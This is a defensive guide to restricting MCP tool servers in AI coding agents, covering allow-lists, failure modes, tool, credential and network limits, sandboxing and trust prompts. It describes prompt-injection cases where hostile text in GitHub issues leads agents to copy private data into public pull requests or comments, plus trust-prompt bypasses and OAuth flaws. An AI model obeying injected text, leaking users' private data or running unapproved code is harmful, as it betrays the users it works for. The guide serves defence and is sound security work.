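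VS Code can also run sessions with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. These agents cannot enforce Copilot's policy, so VS Code disables them by default wherever Copilot's managed settings apply. An administrator can allow them again, but Microsoft warns that they then run without Copilot's server controls. The agents would then need their own allow-lists.

### OpenAI, Google and Cline

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, allows a server only if its name and endpoint both match an approved entry. *Managed configuration* describes these entries in `requirements.toml`, where each approved server has a name and either a command or a web address. The document's example identifies a local server by its command alone, with no arguments. An entry for a general launcher such as `npx` might therefore admit any package that `npx` can run, so listing a program that does only one job is safer.

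ChatGPT's system is more like a catalogue of approved servers. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, only a workspace's administrators and owners can publish a custom server connection, after testing it. On Enterprise and Edu plans, administrators also choose which members can create connections and who can use each one.

Developers who build their own agents get much less help. OpenAI lets them connect the Responses API, its interface for calling models from code, to any remote MCP server on the public internet. They can let tool calls run automatically or require approval. A company using this interface should keep the list of permitted addresses in its own code and check any server address from a user or a model against that list before accepting it.

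Google disables MCP by default in its coding agent, Antigravity, when an organisation manages the agent through Gemini Enterprise. An administrator who enables MCP can list local servers by ID, command and arguments, and remote servers by ID and address. If the entry for a local server includes a command, that command replaces the one the user configured. But the command is optional, and an entry with only an ID appears to leave the user's command in place, which would bring back the weakness of matching by name. Google also describes its controls as "best-effort" in Android Studio and the JetBrains editors, because those programs can add their own MCP tools, which the controls do not cover.

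Matching servers by name can be safe if the name is used only to look up an allow-list entry, as in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. According to Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls*, the agent finds a server's entry by name, replaces the user's address with the administrator's, and deletes any local start command. A user who gives a malicious server an approved name therefore connects to the approved server. This design works only for remote servers, because every entry needs an address.

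In Gemini Enterprise's own data connectors, several policies have to allow a custom MCP server. Google's *Overview of managed policy constraints* gives the example of a project inside a protected network, where the administrator has to lift a general ban on custom MCP servers, add these servers to the permitted data sources, and allow the connection to the server's domain.

Cline, another coding agent, has one of the weaker controls. It compares a local server's configured name with a list of approved IDs, so a user can run an unapproved server by giving it an approved name. A separate, stronger switch blocks every remote server that the organisation didn't supply.

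An empty allow-list means opposite things in different products, which is a trap for anyone who moves a policy between them:

| Host | How it identifies a server | Effect of an empty allow-list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Address or command, with name as a fallback | Blocks all but exempt servers |
| GitHub Copilot | Address or command, with name as a fallback | Blocks all but built-in servers |
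| Codex | Name plus address or command | Blocks all servers |
| Gemini CLI | Name, with the administrator's address substituted | No restriction |
| Cline (local servers) | Name | No restriction |

### When the policy is broken or missing

A control "fails closed" if it blocks everything when something goes wrong, and "fails open" if it lets everything through. Most of these hosts fail closed in some cases and open in others.

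Claude Code fails closed for many mistakes inside a policy. If the value of `allowedMcpServers` is invalid as a whole, Claude Code treats it as an empty list and admits no servers that need the list's permission. If just one entry is invalid, it drops that entry and enforces the others. It treats an invalid `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` as `true`. But it discards an invalid deny-list with a warning, because the only stricter alternative would be to block every server.

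A syntax error in the file is more dangerous. These settings use a text format called JSON, and Anthropic states that a policy file that is not valid JSON contributes no settings. One missing comma can therefore disable the allow-list and every other setting in the file. Claude Code reports the error, but usually to the user rather than the administrator who made the mistake. Administrators should run every policy file through a JSON checker before deploying it.

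GitHub Copilot blocks MCP servers if the policy is malformed or Copilot cannot verify it. Administrators can set `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to make VS Code download a fresh copy of the policy at every start. If the download fails, VS Code blocks all Copilot features until a download succeeds. For the setting to apply the first time a new machine starts VS Code, administrators have to deliver it through device management or a local file, because the machine has not yet received anything from GitHub's servers.

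Amp, a coding agent that checks MCP servers against a registry the organisation chooses, also fails closed. According to Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist*, a machine that cannot reach the registry blocks every MCP server it would otherwise start. Amp's service checks the remote servers that users add in its settings, while the user's machine checks local ones. If the registry is on a private network, staff on that network can use approved local servers, but those remote servers stay blocked because Amp's service cannot reach the registry.

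Amp's registry check is also stricter than GitHub's in that it checks the package a start command would run, and blocks launcher options and environment variables that could substitute different code. It doesn't check the version, so approval of a package covers all its future releases. Clearing the registry's address removes the restriction.

VS Code's registry policy can fail open. Microsoft warns that the policy does not restrict MCP access if the editor has no saved copy and its first attempt to fetch one fails. An editor that has already received the policy keeps using its saved copy during an outage. Microsoft recommends a device policy, stored on the machine itself, for any restriction that must always apply.

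OpenAI's documentation from June 2026 described the same weakness in Codex's cloud-managed requirements. If Codex had no valid saved copy of the requirements and could not fetch a new one, it continued without them. OpenAI may have changed this since, so administrators should test the current version. They can also install the allow-list as a local `requirements.toml` file, which Codex reads without the cloud service.

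If the host fails closed, an outage at the policy service can stop people from working. Keeping a copy of the policy on each machine avoids most of this problem, because the host can enforce the last known list while it is offline. But the copy may be out of date, so a server that the administrator blocked that morning could still connect on some machines.

### Testing the policy

Testing should begin by checking that the policy arrived. In Claude Code, the `/status` command shows which managed source is in force. Since version 2.1.242, it has also listed sources that Claude Code found but skipped, which would expose the accident described above with the console and the file. `claude doctor` lists the entries that Claude Code rejected as invalid. VS Code has a similar command, "Developer: Policy Diagnostics".

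These commands show what the host received, but Microsoft cautions that a delivered value does not prove that every kind of agent session enforces it. The administrator should therefore test the behaviour as an ordinary user:

1. Connect an approved server and call one of its harmless tools.
2. Try to add an unapproved server. In Claude Code, the `claude mcp add` command should fail with a message that enterprise policy does not allow it.
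3. Edit a configuration file by hand so that an unapproved server has an approved server's name.
4. Add an entry for an unapproved server to the user's own allow-list, and check that it has no effect.
5. Disconnect the machine from the policy service, clear any saved policy, and see which servers still connect.

The unapproved server should be a harmless one that the administrator controls, in case the policy doesn't work. A Google tutorial for Antigravity includes a similar exercise. The administrator permits servers for Drive, Docs and Sheets, then adds Google's People server to the local configuration file and refreshes the settings page. Antigravity refuses to connect and labels the server as blocked by administrator policy.

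The whole test needs repeating in each host and session type people use, including cloud sessions and unattended scripts. It is also worth repeating after major updates, since Anthropic, Microsoft and GitHub all changed relevant behaviour during 2026.

Blocked servers can be harder to see in Claude Code and Amp than in Antigravity. When a new policy blocks a server that a Claude Code user has already set up, the server disappears from the user's list without warning or explanation, though a user who tries to reconnect it during a running session gets a message. In some cloud sessions, Claude Code leaves out servers and records their names only in a log that the user doesn't see. Amp's settings pages hide servers that are missing from the registry.

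Anthropic advises administrators to tell affected users which servers a new policy blocks. Otherwise, a developer whose server has disappeared may waste time reinstalling it or switch to an agent with no restrictions. To identify affected users, administrators can configure Claude Code to send the organisation's logging system the names of the servers and tools people use. Collecting these records for a few weeks before the rollout will show which servers people depend on. After the rollout, any unapproved server that still appears in the records indicates a gap in the policy.

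## Limiting what an approved server can do

An allow-list restricts which servers an agent may connect to, but not what the agent sends to an approved server or what that server does next. Qoder, a coding agent, has a list that works much like Claude Code's. Qoder's *MCP Access Control* describes the control as "not a runtime security sandbox" and says it does not cover the scripts an approved server runs, the files it opens or the network requests it makes.

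Administrators can remove much of the risk that remains after approving a server by limiting its tools, then its credentials, network access and the files it can reach. Tool limits are a sensible place to start because they usually take only a line or two of configuration.

### Restricting individual tools

A host normally gives the model every tool that a server offers. Metere's host instead keeps a closed list of tools for each server. For Google's Gmail server, the list includes tools for searching threads and creating drafts. The host refuses any other call before contacting the server, even if the server advertises the tool. An agent that can write drafts but not send them still does most of the email work, and a person can read each message before sending it.

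Codex has a similar control. According to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, a page of the Codex documentation, `enabled_tools` lists the tools that the agent may use from a server, and `disabled_tools` then removes any that the administrator wants to exclude. This entry lets an agent read tickets and comment on them, but not close or delete them:

```toml
[mcp_servers.tickets]
url = "https://mcp.tickets.example/v1"
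enabled_tools = ["search_tickets", "read_ticket", "add_comment"]
```

An allow-list of tools is safer than a deny-list because a server update can add new tools, and the allow-list keeps them from the model until someone has reviewed them.

The host can send GitHub's server a header that lists the tools to load. A user who only needs to read files and pull requests can load two tools instead of 27. GitHub (2025) found that loading three to ten of the most-used tools can cut context use by about 60–90% compared with the default set, which can also make an agent cheaper and faster. But GitHub's server does this filtering itself, so the limit is only good enough if the administrator trusts the server. For a less trusted server, the host or a gateway should do the filtering.

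The most useful division is between tools that read and tools that write. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex setting that lets read-only tools run and requires approval for the others. Codex relies on the server's annotations to identify read-only tools, so the setting suits servers that somebody has already vetted. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that a tool annotated as destructive always needs approval, even if it is also annotated as read-only.

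Read-only tools can also leak data, through a search query or the address of a page they fetch. If an agent handles private data, the administrator should therefore check who receives each tool's arguments as well as whether the tool changes anything.

Without write tools, an agent can diagnose a bug but can't file a report, so the user has to copy the report over by hand. Users will also discover partway through a task that tools are missing and have to ask for them.

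A tool list also doesn't restrict other routes to the same account. If an administrator removes an action from GitHub's tool server, a coding agent with command-line access may still be able to perform it through GitHub's command-line program. VS Code's safety guide tells users to check which Git and GitHub credentials the agent's processes can use. A credential with narrow permissions is a firmer limit than a tool list because the service enforces those permissions no matter which program uses the credential.

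### Narrowing credentials

The review of a server should already have identified the narrowest credential it can work with. If that credential only permits reading, an attempt to delete something will fail even if the server has a tool for it. Somebody could still use the credential in a place or way the user never intended. The server's developer has to prevent most such misuse, but a reviewer can ask whether they have.

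When a user signs in to a remote tool server, an authorization server issues an access token, a string that the host sends with each request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the authorization server establishes who the user is and what they have granted, while the tool server checks the token and applies its own limits. The tool server must check, among other things, the token's audience, meaning the server that the token is for.

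Suppose an employee connects a legitimate calendar server and a malicious weather server, and both use the company's sign-in system. The weather server's operator receives a valid token with every call. If the calendar server accepted any token from that sign-in system, the operator could use the weather server's token to read the employee's appointments. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires each server to reject tokens meant for another server. The host must also name the intended server when it requests a token, though this helps only if the sign-in system supports it.

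Many tool servers mainly pass requests to another service. The simplest design also forwards the host's token to that service, which developers call token passthrough. The Model Context Protocol specification forbids this and requires the tool server to obtain a separate token. According to the protocol's security guidance, passthrough is risky because the service may wrongly assume that the tool server checked the token, and the service's logs may misidentify the caller. Anyone who holds such a token may also be able to bypass the tool server's controls by calling the service directly.

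Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes an unnamed server whose tokens contained the user's name and access key for the service behind it. Anyone who stole a token could bypass the server and use the service directly, so restrictions on individual tools would not have stopped the thief.

### Consent in proxy servers

A tool server that obtains its own token for another service acts as a proxy, which can create a confused deputy problem. The problem starts with registration. A host needs a client ID to connect to an unfamiliar service, but few sign-in systems issue one automatically. Obsidian tested 660 and found only 27 (4%) that did. The proxy's developer therefore registers the proxy once by hand, and every host that connects through it shares that ID.

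The sign-in system treats all these hosts as a single program. After a user approves that program once, the sign-in system may save the decision and skip its consent screen. An attacker can exploit this by registering their own client with the proxy and persuading the user to click a link. If the proxy doesn't ask for consent either, the attacker's client gets access to the user's account without the user seeing a consent screen.

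Under the MCP specification, a proxy must get the user's consent for each newly registered client before it forwards the request to the sign-in system. The consent screen must name the client, list the permissions it requests, and show the address that will receive the access.

Square, a payments company, had such a screen but still had the flaw. Its server did not check that the client had been approved in the same browser that completed the sign-in, so an attacker could give the approval on the victim's behalf. One click could expose the transaction history and bank details of anyone who had previously connected Square's server. Square's first fix covered only newly registered clients, so attackers could still use existing ones. Obsidian reported this and similar flaws in July and August 2025, and the vendors had fixed them by late September.

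The protocol's maintainers added guidance on these flaws that November, but FastMCP, a framework that many developers use to build servers, still had a related flaw in 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) explains that FastMCP's proxy did not properly verify the user's consent when GitHub's sign-in system returned its response. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026), version 3.2.0 fixed the flaw. The July revision of MCP deprecated the kind of automatic registration these attacks rely on, but proxies that support it can still be vulnerable.

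An administrator can't add a consent check to someone else's server, but can partly test for one by connecting a second, different host, which should bring up a consent screen naming that host. The test doesn't show whether the server ties the approval to the browser, so the administrator has to ask the publisher about that.

Per-client consent adds one extra screen for each host. Narrow tokens are more inconvenient, because an agent whose token covers one repository can't compare it with another, and a user with several projects has to manage several tokens.

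### Restricting the network

To sign in to a remote server, a host first gets the sign-in address from that server. A malicious server can supply an address inside the host's own network, causing the host to make a request that the attacker could not make from outside. This attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). It is most dangerous when the host runs in a cloud or a company data centre. Cloud providers usually run a metadata service, reachable only from their own machines, that can give credentials to programs running on them.

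The basic defence is to refuse internal addresses. A security library for the Spring AI framework lacked this check until version 0.1.9, according to *CVE-2026-45609 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The library fetched any sign-in address a server supplied, but only in installations that allowed automatic registration.

A single check at the start is not enough, because the destination can change afterwards. For example, a website can respond with a redirect to another address, which ordinary web software follows automatically. If the host checks only the first address, a malicious server can supply a harmless public address that redirects to an internal one.

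Miggo's *Security Advisory* describes this flaw in ToolHive, a program that runs each tool server in an isolated container. ToolHive checked that the first address used an encrypted connection, but then followed redirects to any address. It already had a guard against internal addresses, and another part of the program refused redirects, but the code that looked up sign-in details used neither protection. That code also ran outside the containers, so isolating the servers did not help. With Amazon's older metadata service, the redirected request would have returned credentials directly. Amazon's newer version and Google's require more than a simple request, so an attacker there would have needed another internal service to exploit. The flaw was still present when Miggo checked in mid-June 2026.

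The destination can also change through the domain name system (DNS), which translates host names into numeric addresses. The owner of a name can change its address at any time. If the host looks up a name, approves the public address, and then looks the name up again to connect, the second lookup may return an internal address.

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) recommends checking the destination's IP address when connecting and again at every redirect. This is one person's draft, not a standard, but the advice matches the protocol's own guidance. It is meant for tool servers, which need this protection if they fetch web pages for a model, because injected text can make the model request an internal address.

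Developers easily make mistakes when writing checks that block requests to internal addresses. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49857* describes a flaw in auth-fetch-mcp, a package that had a list of internal addresses to block. The underlying software rewrote one form of the machine's own address before the check ran, and the check did not recognise the rewritten form. The protocol's maintainers advise against writing such checks by hand and suggest using an egress proxy, a separate program that handles outgoing requests and refuses those to internal destinations. The proxy still works if the host's own check has a bug, provided that the host cannot send requests without going through it.

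A stricter network policy that permits only named domains makes it much harder for a malicious local server to send files to its author, but it can't distinguish between accounts on a permitted service. Anthropic has warned that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data out. The proxy in its sandbox can read the site's name but not the encrypted contents, so it can't distinguish the company's repository from an attacker's. Code inside the sandbox may also be able to disguise which site it is contacting.

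Blocking internal addresses can break a company's own tool servers or sign-in system, which then need exceptions. A list of permitted domains needs an update whenever a service starts using a new domain. The network restriction in Kilo, another coding agent, is the most disruptive. While active, it disables all MCP tool calls, including calls to local servers.

### Sandboxing local servers

A sandbox is a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on a process, whatever code it runs. It needs to restrict both file and network access. Anthropic points out that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the user's keys, and without file limits, it could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

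VS Code can sandbox individual local servers. Using the settings in VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, an administrator could confine a documentation server like this:

```json
{
  "servers": {
    "docs": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/docs-server@2.4.1"],
      "sandboxEnabled": true,
      "sandbox": {
        "filesystem": {
          "allowWrite": ["${workspaceFolder}/docs"],
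          "denyRead": ["${userHome}/.ssh"]
        },
        "network": { "allowedDomains": ["docs-api.example.com"] }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The server can write to the project's `docs` folder, connect to one domain, and read files anywhere except the folder that holds the user's SSH keys. VS Code only lets the administrator list forbidden reads, not permitted ones, so the administrator has to think of every place where secrets might be. Blocking the whole home folder would often block access to the project too.

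When this sandbox is on, VS Code automatically approves the server's tool calls because, according to its reference, the server runs in a controlled environment. This makes sense for a server that only edits files in one folder, but much less sense for one that holds a token for an online account. The sandbox has to allow the connection to the online service, which will then do anything the token permits. Sandboxing such a server can therefore remove a person's last chance to see a message before the agent publishes it.

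VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a setting, `chat.tools.eligibleForAutoApproval`, that requires manual approval for a chosen tool. But VS Code's safety guide cautions that in Copilot sessions, such policies do not always require a person to confirm each call. Administrators should test the setting with the sandbox on and remove any tool that must not run unattended.

VS Code's server sandbox works only on macOS and Linux, and only for servers defined in the editor's own configuration format, not the portable `.mcp.json` format.

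According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies only to shell commands, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. An administrator can isolate Claude Code and its local servers together by running Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. An administrator can also sandbox a single server by starting it through Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program that Anthropic recommends for standalone MCP servers. This changes the server's start command. Because Claude Code's allow-list compares the whole command, listing only the sandboxed version blocks the ordinary one. Users must not be able to edit the runtime's settings, or they could loosen the sandbox without changing the command.

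Sandboxes break some software. Anthropic has listed Docker, a common way to package and run programs, as incompatible with its sandbox. Each server that needs access to another folder or domain also requires another exception. A sandbox on the user's machine does not restrict a remote server.

### An issue tracker that returns a stranger's text

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how these limits can fail even when no server is malicious. The researchers connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official server, using an account with one public repository and several private ones. They then filed an issue containing hostile instructions in the public repository, as anyone on GitHub could. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the instructions, collected information from the private repositories, and put it in a public pull request, including the user's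 salary and plans to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks before each tool call by default, but many users choose to always allow them.

Several limits would not have stopped the leak. The server was on the approved list, used the right token for the right service, and had no need to contact an internal address. A sandbox would have had to allow connections to GitHub, and the data left through GitHub.

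Other limits would have helped to varying degrees:

| Limit | Effect on this leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools | Stops it, unless another tool can send data out | The agent can't comment or open pull requests |
| Token for the public repository only | Stops it | The agent can't work on private repositories |
| One repository per session | Stops it for the tools that the rule covers | The user needs a new session for each repository |
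| Hiding text from outsiders | Stops it, unless a trusted contributor's account is the source | The agent can't sort outsiders' bug reports |
| Removing hidden text | Stops it only if the attacker hid the instructions | Little |
| Scanning for secrets | Blocks passwords and keys, but not a salary | Little |

Invariant Labs proposed the one-repository rule because it found ordinary token permissions too rigid. The host, or a program between the host and the server, compares each call with earlier ones and stops the agent from moving to another repository. Neither this rule nor a narrow GitHub token protects data the agent gets from other servers. If the agent can also read the user's email, it can copy messages into a pull request.

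GitHub's server has an optional "lockdown mode" that hides issues and comments in public repositories if their authors lack permission to change the code. GitHub recommends switching it off for agents that sort issues or detect spam, which are the agents most exposed to strangers' text. By default, the server filters out invisible characters and other hidden text, but this filter doesn't stop a request written in visible text. GitHub (2025) also introduced scanning for passwords and keys in tool calls that involve public repositories.

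In July 2026, a similar leak got past the more elaborate protections of GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says these protections include keeping secrets away from the agent, checking everything it writes, and using a firewall with an allow-list. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, adds that a workflow must declare each kind of change it will make, and that GitHub blocks all others.

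Noma Security used a public issue to make an agent copy private data into a public comment. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow had permission to post comments and to read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The data never had to leave GitHub, and blocking undeclared changes could not have prevented the leak because the workflow was meant to post comments.

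The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports the researchers' view that no change to the code can fix this, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured. Both descriptions are fair, since nobody can reliably filter out every hostile request, and an agent that answers public issues rarely needs to read private repositories. GitHub's `allowed-repos` setting limits which repositories the agent can read, but its documented default is "all", so the administrator has to narrow it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the restriction covers GitHub's command-line program as well as its tool server, so the agent can't use either one to read excluded repositories.

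A good rule for any agent that reads strangers' text is that it should only have access to data that everyone who could read its output is already allowed to see. An injection may still make the agent post something foolish, but it can't expose data to people who weren't allowed to see it. The drawback is that people who work on both public and private projects need separate agents with separate credentials, and have to carry information between the two themselves.

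## What a trust prompt must show before a server starts

Limits on tools, credentials and network access matter only once somebody has decided to run the server. On a machine without a managed allow-list, the user makes that decision in a trust prompt, which must appear before the server starts.

Approving each tool call can't replace a trust prompt before startup, because a local server can read the user's files as soon as it starts, and the model may not call one of its tools until an hour later, if ever. A malicious server can do this without offering a working tool, and the session with the agent will look normal.

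In earlier versions of VS Code, clicking an MCP server's install button added the server to the editor's configuration and, if the server was local, immediately ran its start command without asking the user, according to Den Delimarsky's post *Visual Studio Code And The MCP Installation Prompt*. Microsoft later added a dialog that displays the command.

### What MCP requires

Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, proposed making such a dialog compulsory for every host that lets users add a local server with one click. The proposal is now final. Under Model Context Protocol's current security guidance, the host must:

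- show the exact command, including its arguments, without truncation;
- identify the operation as potentially dangerous because it runs code on the user's system;
- require explicit approval before it continues;
- let the user cancel.

The guidance also recommends, but does not require, that hosts highlight suspicious commands, warn about access to sensitive folders, explain that the server has the same privileges as the host, and start the server in a sandbox.

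The host has to show the whole start command because it can contain an entire program. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by Utevsky for the security company Adversa AI, describes an attack in which the malicious code was in the command itself, and the repository contained no script for a reviewer or scanner to find. A dialog showing the full command, rather than only the server's name, would have exposed the code.

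A command reveals much less when it names a package or a file. A user can't tell from `npx -y @example/docs-server@2.4.1` what the package does. They can only check that the command is the one they expected, for example by comparing it with the publisher's instructions or their organisation's catalogue. This check is still worthwhile because it catches a substituted package.

A trust prompt that shows a server's command can still hide settings that change what code runs. *Envade* (Luz, 2026) found that VS Code's install dialog displayed five fields of a server's configuration and saved five more without showing them. The hidden fields included environment variables, which are settings that many programs read and act on before they run any of their own code. An attacker could therefore create an install link with a familiar package and the correct command, and still make the server run the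 attacker's code first.

The dialog also hid the HTTP headers that the host sends to a remote server. An attacker could put their own login details in those headers, and the user's agent would then work inside the attacker's account without the user noticing. Microsoft fixed both problems in version 1.119.1, which displays environment variables and headers. MCP's rule covers only the command and its arguments, so a host could follow it fully and still have this flaw.

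Cursor, another coding agent, already displayed environment variables and warned users when a configuration came from an external source. But Utevsky reports that an install link could give Cursor a command so long that part of it scrolled out of view, the kind of truncation MCP forbids.

Even a complete dialog depends on the user to spot a malicious command. Delimarsky acknowledges that people may approve one despite the warnings, and that a skilled attacker can make it look legitimate. On den.dev, he points out that Windows has supported signed programs since the 1990s and that users click through the warnings anyway. He expects sandboxing to help more than the other further protections he discusses.

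### One answer for a whole folder

MCP's rule covers one-click installation, but many local servers are defined in a project's files instead. A team can list its servers in a file such as `.mcp.json` and store it with the code, so everyone who copies the repository gets the same tools. Coding agents usually approve these servers through folder trust, where one approval covers the project folder and every server its files define.

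With a folder trust prompt, the user judges the whole project rather than the particular command shown in a prompt for one server. A developer may answer based on the project's reputation or a quick look at the code, without knowing that the project defines any servers.

Attackers have already exploited this kind of trust. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects. VS Code then ran tasks defined in those projects.

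Utevsky compared the folder prompts of four command-line coding agents. In all four, the project's servers started as soon as the user accepted the prompt. The preselected answer was always yes, so pressing Enter once started the servers.

| Agent | Mentions MCP servers | Lists the servers | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Yes |
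| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Gemini CLI gave users the most information, but the project's author chooses the server names. Utevsky's example of a malicious server was called `linter`, after a common type of code checker. A careful user would learn that a server was about to start, but not what it would run.

Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* describes a scan that runs before the user decides whether to trust a folder. The dialog lists MCP servers, custom commands, skills, settings that override the user's own, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session. It also flags dangerous settings, such as those that approve tools automatically or disable the sandbox. However, folder trust is off by default, according to the same documentation, so users have to enable it before they see the dialog.

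Claude Code's dialog was more informative before version 2.1, when it included a warning that `.mcp.json` could run code and an option to trust the folder with MCP disabled. The replacement that Utevsky tested displays the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a notice that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". The word "here" understates the risk, because a local server can also read files elsewhere on the machine.

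The lost warning seems to have begun as a security fix. In 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a project's hooks ran without further confirmation once the user had trusted the folder (*Caught in the Hook*, Check Point Research, 2026). Anthropic responded with a stronger dialog that mentioned commands in `.mcp.json`.

### Projects that approved their own servers

Claude Code had a more basic fault than unclear wording, because it let a project approve its own servers. Claude Code normally asks the user before it uses a server from `.mcp.json`, but it skipped the question for any server approved in the project's own settings file. That file could approve all the project's servers with `enableAllProjectMcpServers`, or selected ones with `enabledMcpjsonServers`.

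These settings have a legitimate purpose, which is to let a team share tools without each member approving every server. In a stranger's repository, though, whoever wrote the server also approves it. A third setting, `permissions.allow`, let a project approve individual tool calls in advance.

Anthropic has fixed three related flaws:

| Flaw | What a project's settings could do | Fixed in version |
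|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Start the project's servers before the user answered the trust prompt | 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Send the user's API key to an attacker before the user answered | 2.0.65 |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Stop the trust prompt from appearing | 2.1.53 |

In each case, Claude Code acted on the project's settings before the user had said whether they trusted the project. When Donenfeld and Vanunu tested the first flaw with a server whose command opened the calculator, the calculator appeared on top of the unanswered trust prompt. According to the third flaw's entry in MITRE's public CVE catalogue, *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026), Claude Code read its permission mode from the project's settings before deciding whether to show the prompt, so a project could select a mode in which the prompt did not appear.

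Accounts of the second fix differ. Donenfeld and Vanunu report that Claude Code now waits for the user to accept the prompt before it sends any API requests. Utevsky instead says project files are blocked from changing the responsible setting. If Anthropic changed only the timing, a malicious project could still redirect API requests once the user accepted the prompt.

Utevsky argues that Anthropic fixed each flaw separately without reviewing the general practice of letting project files determine security decisions. After the three fixes, a project's files could still approve its own servers once the user trusted the folder.

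Anthropic was stricter about a related setting, `bypassPermissions`, which lets the model use Claude Code's built-in tools without asking. If a project requests it, the user gets a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected. The server settings triggered no such warning, though Utevsky considers them more dangerous because they start a program of the project author's choice without any action by the model. Anthropic answered that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the extra warning is an additional layer of defence on one of them.

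### Whether trusting a folder is consent

Anthropic declined Utevsky's report. It holds that a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's whole configuration, including its servers and the settings that approve them. Anthropic considers it a vulnerability if a server starts before the user accepts, but intended behavior if it starts afterwards. A company statement in Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* likens this to VS Code's folder trust. Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but objects that the prompt does not show users what they are agreeing to.

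A good argument for Anthropic's boundary is that a project can run code in so many ways that a list of servers might reassure users too much. In August 2026, Datadog Security Labs demonstrated an attack on Claude Code that used neither a server nor a hook. The project's settings changed where Claude Code looked for Git, which it runs automatically at startup, so it ran a program from the repository instead. A dialog that listed every server would not have revealed this. Datadog advises users to treat trusting a project like running its setup script.

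But this is also a reason to tell users plainly that the project's code will run. The dialog could do so in one sentence, and Claude Code's earlier dialog came much closer. A developer who reads "one you trust" may reasonably think the question is whether the source code is malicious, and that nothing will run until they ask for it. If they agree on that understanding, their consent doesn't mean much.

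The comparison with VS Code also helps Anthropic less than it might seem. Both products put the trust boundary in much the same place, but Claude Code users cross it by pressing Enter on a dialog at startup. According to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*, the editor now opens an unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode by default, which disables agents and blocks tasks and terminals. Users can read and edit the files for as long as they like before deciding whether to trust the folder.

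So Anthropic's boundary is defensible, but the prompt that Utevsky tested did not explain it well enough.

Datadog Security Labs found that OpenAI's Codex requires users to review the exact definition of most hooks before they run, but starts a project's MCP servers as soon as the user trusts the project folder, with no second review. Hooks and local servers both run commands that the project's author chose, so there seems to be no good reason to require a second review only for hooks.

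### What has changed in Claude Code

Anthropic's current security documentation describes two separate prompts in interactive sessions: one for the folder, and another for the servers in the project's `.mcp.json`.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code now ignores server approvals committed to a project's settings if the user has not trusted the folder, and leaves the servers pending. Since version 2.1.207, it has also waited for folder trust before applying approvals from `.claude/settings.local.json`, except in the user's own configuration folder. This file is meant for a developer's private settings, but Utevsky had warned that a malicious repository could supply one.

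These changes may not close the gap that Utevsky reported. The documentation rules out committed approvals only in untrusted folders, which implies that they take effect once the user accepts the folder prompt. If so, a malicious project can still skip the server prompt.

An administrator can check this with a test project that contains a harmless server and a committed approval for it. If no server prompt appears after the user trusts the folder, the gap is still open. Managed settings can close it, but Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, says in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that his company has not often seen organisations configure them securely.

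### When nobody is there to answer

Developers also run coding agents on build machines, which test and package code automatically, so no one is there to answer a trust prompt. The risk is greatest when an agent reviews pull requests, because almost anyone can submit one to a public project, and the proposed changes can include a server definition.

Anthropic's GitHub Action, a ready-made component that runs Claude Code on pull requests, had this flaw until version 1.0.74. NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail* explains that the action downloaded the contributor's version of the project, read its `.mcp.json` and enabled every server in it. A malicious server could then steal any API keys and tokens available to the workflow. The attack required a privileged user or an automatic trigger to start the action on that pull request, according to OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q*, an entry in a database of open-source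 vulnerabilities.

The action now restores `.mcp.json` and the `.claude` folder from the base branch, the version of the project that the contributor wants to change, so contributors can no longer add servers through a pull request. Teams that pinned an older version of the action have to update it themselves.

Anthropic declined Utevsky's report on interactive sessions but later treated the build-machine case as a vulnerability. That distinction makes sense because no user had accepted a trust prompt on the build machine, so nobody had consented to the contributor's configuration.

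Google fixed a comparable flaw in Gemini CLI in April 2026. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives it the maximum severity score of 10. In unattended runs, Gemini CLI had automatically trusted its working folder and loaded the project's configuration and environment variables. Since version 0.39.1, it has required explicit trust. If folder trust is enabled and the folder is untrusted, it stops with an error.

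Whoever sets up the workflow can grant trust in advance with an environment variable. Google tells them to set it even for workflows that handle untrusted contributions, once they have hardened the workflow. Setting the variable records that someone has accepted responsibility, but it does not check the folder's contents.

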